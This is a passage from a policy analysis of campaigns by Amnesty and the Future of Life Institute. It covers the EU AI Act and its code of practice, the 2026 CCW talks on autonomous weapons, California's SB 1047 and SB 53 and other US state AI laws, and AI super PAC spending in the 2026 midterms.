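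The Future of Life Institute fought the exemption. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". The deal reached in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, gave each side something. Most developers only have transparency duties, including publishing a summary of their training data and having a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory described the result as a major victory for Big Tech, and Mistral's director, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

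The Act's binding duties on the most powerful models were a gain for FLI over the Commission's proposal, and they addressed the dangers it worries about most. FLI's claim to have helped shape the Act is credible, given its early work. But after ChatGPT, the EU would probably have adopted some rules for these models without FLI's campaign. FLI is more likely to have influenced the content of those rules, though nobody has yet traced a particular clause to it.

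### A divided civil society?

The groups that worked on the Act disagreed about which risks to prioritise. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) compares the arguments of two very active organisations chosen to represent this basic division. Older digital rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer AI-focused groups from the United States mainly wanted protection against existential and systemic risks. Fenner thinks civil society has so little room to influence EU policy that one view of risk is likely to prevail over the other. In a related paper, Fenner attributes the difference to the groups' institutions, organisation and funding.

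This matches the contrast between Amnesty and FLI. But comparing two organisations chosen to illustrate a division can't show how deep it is, and different arguments sometimes lead to the same demands.

Several joint documents suggest that FLI's demands overlapped considerably with those of digital rights groups. FLI and leading digital rights groups both signed the October 2022 letter, which gave anti-Muslim bias, encouragement of self-harm and leaks of personal data as examples of harm and didn't mention extinction. Shortly before the final negotiations, FLI also signed a letter that the campaign group Avaaz published in *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. The twelve signatories demanded compulsory rights assessments for all high-risk uses, public and private, and binding rules for general-purpose models instead of voluntary codes. FLI was therefore defending the rights groups'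 main procedural demand as well as its own.

Rights groups in turn gave some support to FLI's push to regulate general-purpose systems, despite disagreeing with it about the risk of human extinction. The July 2023 statement that Amnesty helped draft called for clear obligations on developers of these systems, such as OpenAI. In April 2023 a group including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who strongly criticised FLI's pause letter, had also argued for regulating the systems throughout their development and use.

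Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and doesn't show where a group spent its staff time. Amnesty's name is missing from both the October letter and the Avaaz letter, and FLI's is missing from the July statement, which made many demands on policing and migration. Corporate Europe Observatory signed the Avaaz letter with FLI, yet in *Byte by byte* it argued that the focus on existential risk helped Big Tech by distracting from present harms. The division Fenner describes is real, but on the Act the groups differed mostly in their priorities. The division mattered more once officials had to decide which risks companies must check for.

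### The code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and general, so the Commission organised a code of practice to explain how companies could comply. Companies don't have to sign it, though they still have to obey the Act. Thirteen independent experts began work in September 2024, and the final code appeared in July 2025 after about a thousand people and organisations had taken part.

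Participation in the drafting was very unequal, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Other participants couldn't unmute themselves, so they submitted questions in advance through an online platform, voted for the ones they liked, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

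Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied anyone had received "structural favouring". Google had complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers, but greater numbers are little use if the developers have the private meetings. Some of the inequality came from the Act itself, which, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, gives developers a leading role in the code and others a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all.

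The clearest evidence of industry influence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked the experts to make assessing it optional, and the third draft did so. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies had coordinated. The experts may have had legal reasons for the change, but the evidence that lobbying influenced it is stronger than in most cases.

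The final code requires signatories to its safety chapter to examine four risks in every case: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They consider discrimination and other threats to rights when deciding whether to assess anything else. These priorities are much closer to FLI's concerns than to Amnesty's, which gives some support to Fenner's prediction that one view of risk would win. But FLI may not have caused this outcome. Companies had their own reason to prefer a short list of extreme dangers, which most models will never cause, to a duty to test for discrimination, which may occur every day.

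FLI wasn't satisfied with the process either. While the experts were still drafting, Risto Uuk, its head of EU policy and research, said the Commission's approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". FLI published a website on the Act and a biweekly newsletter to help outsiders keep up.

The companies' strongest advantage was their ability to refuse to sign. A code without OpenAI or Google would have embarrassed the Commission, whereas the drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out. *Regulating AI Agents* counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta still refusing. Industry didn't get everything it wanted. On the day the code came out, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called it a "disproportionate burden" on developers, although a trade association would be expected to say that even about a compromise it could accept.

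### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed changing them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. It presented the package as simplification. More than 40 groups objected to delaying the high-risk rules but failed to prevent the delay. Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the changes to the AI Act in May 2026, and the changes came into force on 27 July.

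| Part of the Act | Before the omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, benefits and policing | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Commission enforcement from August 2026 | No delay |
| "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

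The delay covers the fundamental rights impact assessment. The coalition's clearest win in the Act therefore won't bind anyone until December 2027.

Industry had asked for relief. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with what large technology companies and their associations wanted. Similar wording shows that companies liked the proposals, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused them. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, the Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and the Trump administration was pressing it to loosen its digital rules. All of these favored looser rules, so it's hard to say how much the lobbying added.

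The objectors' main problem was that no institution supported them. In 2023 rights groups could supply arguments to a Parliament that wanted a stronger law, but in 2026 the Parliament also wanted the delay. A Fudan University comparison of the negotiating positions found that the postponement was the least controversial of the major changes and that fundamental rights caused more friction. When the talks first broke down, the main dispute was about machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

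The parts of the Act that FLI campaigned for fared better. *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* notes that the amendments kept the timetable for general-purpose models. FLI may have had little to do with this. The duties on these models had already applied for months, and most leading developers had signed a code they could accept, so companies had less to gain from a delay.

The omnibus's one clear extension of the Act's prohibitions is the nudification ban, which also covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The most likely cause is a scandal in January 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok were posting large numbers of sexualised images of women and children, made from ordinary photographs, on Elon Musk's social network X. The Parliament and the Council settled their positions on the omnibus two months later.

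Groups that work on women's and children's rights had warned about such apps for years, so they had a demand ready when the scandal came. But neither Amnesty nor FLI can claim much credit for the ban. The harm was visible, the victims were easy to sympathise with, and few companies would publicly defend the product. Campaigners had none of those advantages when they asked governments to give up facial recognition.

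## Thirteen years of campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Amnesty and FLI have long agreed on at least one demand, a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The working definition in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It excludes a drone whose pilot decides on each strike, though a software update might bring that drone under the definition.

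Human Rights Watch and several other NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown to more than 250 organisations. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that a person can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

In November 2013, soon after the campaign began, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The coalition can't take all the credit, because Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had called for a moratorium that May. The parties held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

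Amnesty is a leading member of the coalition, and its particular contribution has been to ask what happens when the police get these weapons. In a 2015 report it argued that officers may use lethal force only when necessary to protect life, and that a machine can't make that judgement. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so even a strong treaty negotiated there would probably leave policing out. Amnesty has therefore spent years supporting a process that could achieve at most part of what it wants.

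### A letter and a film

FLI joined the cause in July 2015, when it presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. FLI called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and warned that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at FLI, still made this argument in November 2026, when she said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that criminal groups and individuals could buy or even build such weapons.

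The signatories were well placed to make this demand because they were experts asking governments to outlaw one use of their own work. FLI compared them to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. The later pause letter made a much harder request, asking companies to stop something that was making them rich.

In November 2017 FLI and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill politicians and students. FLI had no real victims to show, and the film partly made up for this by depicting fictional ones. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva during the expert group's first meeting, and millions of people watched it online.

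Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected that the film's scenario was implausible. He thought defences against small drones would improve, and that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from building such drones. Russell and three FLI colleagues replied that a ban could still prevent arms manufacturers from making them by the million. Their reply is reasonable for mass-produced drones but weaker for those assembled from commercial parts, the kind Hehir now worries about.

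The film can't have caused the formal talks, because governments had agreed to them in December 2016. Three more states endorsed a ban during the week of the screening, but diplomats normally bring their instructions from home. The film more likely influenced the public, but view counts don't show whether viewers changed their minds.

### Counting supporters

The coalition has kept better track of its supporters than most AI campaigns have. The figures up to 2019 come from Human Rights Watch's list of governments calling for a ban, and later figures measure different commitments.

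| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1 | A ban |
| End of 2014 | 5 | A ban |
| End of 2015 | 9 | A ban |
| End of 2016 | 19 | A ban |
| End of 2017 | 22 | A ban |
| End of 2018 | 28 | A ban |
| End of 2019 | 30 | A ban |
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving to negotiations on the expert group's text |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | Moving to negotiations on the expert group's text |
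| November 2026 | 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it |

The largest early rise in the number of countries supporting a ban came in 2016, the year after FLI's letter. Nine of that year's ten new supporters were Latin American, so regional diplomacy explains the rise better than a letter from scientists does. China was listed as a supporter from 2018, although it wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, not their development.

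The increase from 42 to over 70 is more informative, because both counts concern the same step. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports the figure of 42, from a joint statement in Geneva, and a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026) reports over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. So at least two dozen governments came to support negotiations within a year, while the campaign was lobbying for that change.

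Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the figure of 98 midway through the review conference, but according to Jurist it included states that were merely "open to" negotiating an instrument. The coalition's broader tally of states that had endorsed a binding instrument in any forum was already above 120 in 2025. The lower figure doesn't mean that support had fallen, since the two counts cover different occasions and not every country has joined the CCW.

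Votes at the UN General Assembly are a more independent measure, because governments cast them on the record. These are the results in its First Committee, which handles disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finishing the expert group's text with a view to negotiations |
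| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Moving to negotiations in the CCW |

The majority hardly changed, but the resolutions became more demanding, and governments that had voted for a report in 2023 voted for negotiations in 2026. Opposition became more serious too. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. In 2026 the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against and China abstained, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

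Forces outside the coalition were also pushing governments this way. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and Pope Leo XIV had called for action. Drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Public evidence isn't enough to separate the campaign's effect from that of these wars.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties went into the review conference with the appeal from FLI's New York forum and a starting text, the report that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the report covers responsible human command, limits on targets and areas, and ways to switch a weapon off. It also states that responsibility can't pass to a machine.

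The report had lost much during the negotiations. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recounts that in March Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegates deleted whatever anyone disliked. The experts couldn't agree on any new prohibitions. The final text doesn't include a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, though the idea had wide support.

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva on 16 November, still bound by their consensus rule. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the talks continued informally to get round its veto.

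Governments had brought very different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty drafted within a year. Another proposal, which had clear majority support early in the week, allowed two years. The United States proposed up to five years of work on a non-binding text.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol (a treaty added to the CCW) | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
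| Two-year proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours of the talks. A "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still provided for the parties to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions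 and restrictions were gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and these meetings were closed, so some of the detail is hearsay. The official record doesn't name the objectors. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the parties settled on "elaborate" without committing to binding rules, and other news accounts agree about Russia's role. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts. Russia may therefore have been blocking on behalf of several quieter governments.

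The experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and again in 2028. They must then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could stop it just as they did in November.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That description has some merit. The expert group's previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the group's chair in Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group must now write the instrument itself, and the deadline is closer to what treaty supporters wanted than to the American proposal.

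Campaigners, however, were disappointed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states hadn't agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, complained that they would "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The decision was a small advance on the old mandate but a clear defeat for the demand that Amnesty and FLI share.

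### Why some governments refused

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and could follow it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about speed is fair, since treaties can take years to enter into force. But states can also easily ignore the kind of document that is quick to revise. Greater precision could protect civilians in some attacks, though this supports allowing particular systems rather than having no binding rules on any of them.

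Russia maintained that international humanitarian law, the existing law of war, already covers these weapons. Treaty supporters accept that the law applies but answer that the states that drafted it didn't have automated targeting in mind. The expert group's text repeats general principles that everyone already accepts, which don't settle how unpredictable a weapon may be before using it becomes unlawful. In an earlier working paper Russia had also insisted on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which is probably the more important reason for its position. A government that expects autonomous weapons to help it win wars has little reason to accept limits that its enemies might evade.

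Japan's position shows that smaller military powers share this worry. In 2024 its government said it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. But it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones, and wanted the countries with advanced technology to take part. If Japan joined a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea, it would be bound by limits that these neighbours had not accepted.

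A majority of governments could win votes in New York but not a treaty in Geneva, because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding and the 98 supporters couldn't outvote the rest in the CCW. They could have refused the weak text and let the conference fail, but a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia and the United States were willing to leave without an agreement, which gave them a stronger bargaining position.

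### Landmines and cluster munitions

Earlier campaigns faced the same obstacle and got around it by moving negotiations to another forum. In May 1996 a CCW conference tightened the rules on landmines without banning anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December.

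The history of cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) is an even closer match. In November 2006, a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway then offered to host talks outside the CCW, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

The consensus rule later helped the campaigners. In 2011 the United States and other major producers tried to pass a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in the CCW. Governments that supported the ban blocked the protocol because they feared it would make the weapons look acceptable again.

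The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters argue that the stigma still reaches beyond the members, and the United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have since left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. If governments abandon a ban on an old and fairly crude weapon under pressure, they may be even less willing to give up a weapon they expect to decide future wars.

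There are other reasons to doubt that the route would work as well for autonomous weapons. Landmines had maimed tens of thousands of people, and surgeons and survivors could describe what the weapons did. Governments can also recognise, count and destroy mines, whereas inspectors can't tell from the outside whether software or a person chooses a drone's targets.

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before any army had used it in war. Its supporters had few injured people to point to, but the major powers accepted it anyway. They seem to have thought they could do without blinding lasers, and they don't regard autonomous weapons that way.

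After the conference, Løvold wrote that serious states would have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could use the General Assembly, as states did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, led the civil society campaign for that treaty. It binds only the countries that joined, and no nuclear-armed state has. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably bind mostly countries that weren't going to build many of the weapons, though it could still affect exports, investors and the reputation of armies that used them.

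### Influence without a treaty

Because no treaty has been agreed, researchers have mostly studied how the campaign arose and what it asked for. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examined why only some problems become global campaigns, and argued that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. A small committee of scientists and philosophers had been warning about armed robots since 2009, but the cause became a global campaign only after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012. By this account, the decisive early step was NGOs persuading other NGOs, before many governments were involved.

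Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer are more critical. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that it copied a strategy that didn't suit its subject. Autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, so it's hard to stigmatise as a category. They recommended focusing on a duty to keep human control and on human dignity. The failure in Geneva fits their prediction but doesn't prove their explanation, because Russia would probably have rejected a better-designed campaign too.

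Campaigners' influence on language is easier to trace. The British NGO Article 36, a founding member of the coalition, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. FLI used it in its 2015 letter, and the ICRC used it in its appeal after the 2026 conference. At one earlier session Russia and the United States had objected even to references to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. By September 2025 governments were arguing about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" should mean. A researcher could follow these steps through dated papers and show fairly convincingly that campaigners helped set the terms of the debate.

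It would be much harder to show that any army behaves differently as a result. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2018) argued that armed forces also create norms through the weapons they develop and use, so practice can establish what counts as acceptable before diplomats write any rules. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. The next session of the expert group starts on 1 March 2027.

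## American AI laws and the 2026 elections

An American state can pass an AI law on its own, whereas in Geneva one government could block all the others. Campaigners therefore have many more chances to win in the states, and there are many recorded votes to study. These votes are harder to interpret than they seem, because a bill can pass after losing most of what its supporters wanted, and a candidate can win for reasons unrelated to AI.

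### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the campaign group Economic Security California Action. They wanted the developers of the largest AI models to take responsibility for preventing catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on the power grid. FLI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and was then cautiously in favour.

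Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and said this could give the public false confidence. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report focused mainly on transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, largely followed their recommendations. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

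| Subject | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million | For the main duties, those above the same computing threshold with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
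| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
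| Large buyers of computing power | Operators must check who they are | No such duty |
| Penalties | In serious cases, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees |

The largest concession was dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a developer's judgement that a model was safe enough. SB 53 mainly holds developers to plans they write themselves. A company that promises rigorous tests and skips them risks a fine, but it can reduce that risk by promising less. Because the law does not require audits, officials may also find it hard to tell which promises a company has kept.

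Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't fully explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, and its revenue test limits the main duties to even fewer companies. But it requires less of developers, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered at least as much as the choice of models. By 2025, Newsom also had an expert report to rely on, and leading companies were already publishing safety plans.

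Campaigners can claim considerable credit for SB 53, since it had the same author as SB 1047 and two of the same sponsors. The law was a success compared with what California had before, which was no binding rules. It was less of one compared with SB 1047, because campaigners gave up most of the provisions that would have let the state act before a disaster.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York reached the same kind of compromise within a single bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 with support from Encode and other safety groups. It too would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology associations and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

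The release ban was removed, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Supporters kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

In 2026, Illinois passed what a Future of Life Institute newsletter called "America's strongest AI safety bill". That is a supporter's judgment, and after the concessions in California and New York, a bill could be the strongest without restoring everything in SB 1047.

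Colorado moved in the opposite direction, repealing its 2024 AI statute before it took effect. The statute addressed discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, the kind of harm that concerns Amnesty. It would have required developers and users of those systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. Consumer, labour and civil rights groups defended it. Business groups wanted to weaken or delay it, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations publicly when he signed it. Legislators first postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law relies mostly on telling people about automated decisions and giving them some recourse.

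One likely reason for the contrast is the number of organisations affected. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very rich companies, some of which were already doing what it requires. Colorado's statute covered employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals across the state, so it had many more opponents, and they could point to local jobs. If this is right, laws to prevent catastrophes may be easier to pass than laws against discrimination, even though discrimination is much better documented.

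### The fight over preemption

Companies that failed to stop AI laws in the states could still get Congress to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did Republican governors, child safety groups, musicians' organisations and FLI. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband funding, then by shortening it to five years with exceptions. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated the shorter version and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

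The campaign clearly won, but senators agreed less than the margin suggests. By the time they voted, the compromise had collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it. The moratorium also included no federal rules to replace the state ones, so a senator could reject it and still want a single national law.

In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order, which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. It criticised Colorado's statute by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that again included preemption. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported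 that Trump was still pressing for a federal framework to override "cumbersome" state laws.

The administration was open to some control of AI. In April, when an interviewer asked about an AI kill switch, Trump said "there should be" one. In May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, treated a new White House working group as an admission that Big Tech can't regulate itself.

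The practical argument for preemption is that developers sell the same model in every state, so a company may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Voters in Texas could then end up living under a law made in California. State laws also differ in their definitions, deadlines and regulators. A developer could have to report the same incident to offices in California and New York on different timetables. Supporters of preemption add that regulation protects incumbents because large companies can afford the lawyers and start-ups can't.

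The other argument is that fifty state legislatures could slow American companies while China makes one decision for the whole country. "We have to be unified. China is unified," Trump said when he signed the December order (quoted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

The point about start-ups is weak against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It was stronger against Colorado's original statute. New York copied much of California's law, which shows that states can reduce the differences themselves. A strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a lenient one would. The two sides mostly disagree about how demanding the single rulebook should be, and whether states should have to stop legislating before it exists. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million to a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state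 progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

### The money in the midterms

Both sides took the dispute into the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and one set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the other biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

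Its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and relies heavily on money from Anthropic. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit on the condition that it not be spent on elections, while its chief executive and some of its researchers gave directly to the committees. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors funded two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

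Groups that favour AI regulation outspent the industry side in these races, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Four days before the election, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) had put the industry ahead, by $29 million to $21 million. Its figure for the groups that favour regulation seems to leave out about $15 million that Public First spent on one losing primary candidate. Other trackers give a total of $79 million across 68 seats, so all of these figures depend on which committees and races each source includes.

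That primary candidate was Bores, who ran for Congress in New York City after writing the RAISE Act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry committees wanted to punish legislators who pushed state AI rules. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost in June to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had campaigned on AI safety. At most, the industry showed other legislators that writing such a law could draw heavy spending against them.

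The industry became much more careful after June. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries. Only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

The AI industry spent more supporting Darline Graham than any other candidate in a competitive race. Graham, a Republican, had taken over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in South Carolina in July. Estimates of the industry's support for her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super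 PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

### Why win rates mislead

Political committees like to advertise their candidates' win rates. At one point in the primary season, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future-backed candidates whose contests were over had won, but the races were not close, so the figure is not impressive.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, is the clearest example of a win rate inflated by safe races. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost.

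A fairer test compares wins with the number a committee could expect if its money had no effect. Take an invented committee that enters 20 races. Its candidates have a 95% chance in 16 of them and an even chance in the other four. Without any help from the committee, they should win about 17:

(16 × 0.95) + (4 × 0.5) = 17.2

If 17 of them win, the committee can announce an 85% success rate without having changed any of the results. The money may still buy access to politicians, since a member of Congress in a safe seat may remember who helped her, but that is different from influencing voters.

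Sources disagree even about which races were close. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) describes South Carolina as the only competitive general election race Leading the Future entered, which would mean it lost its only close race. Gage counts three and says it lost them all. Adding Florida's 25th district, which Sataua lists among the closest contests, gives one win out of four.

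In the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and cryptocurrency committees rarely mentioned their own industries in their advertisements and instead promised to fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026). A voter persuaded by one of those advertisements wasn't expressing an opinion about AI.

### Was the "pro-human movement" winning?

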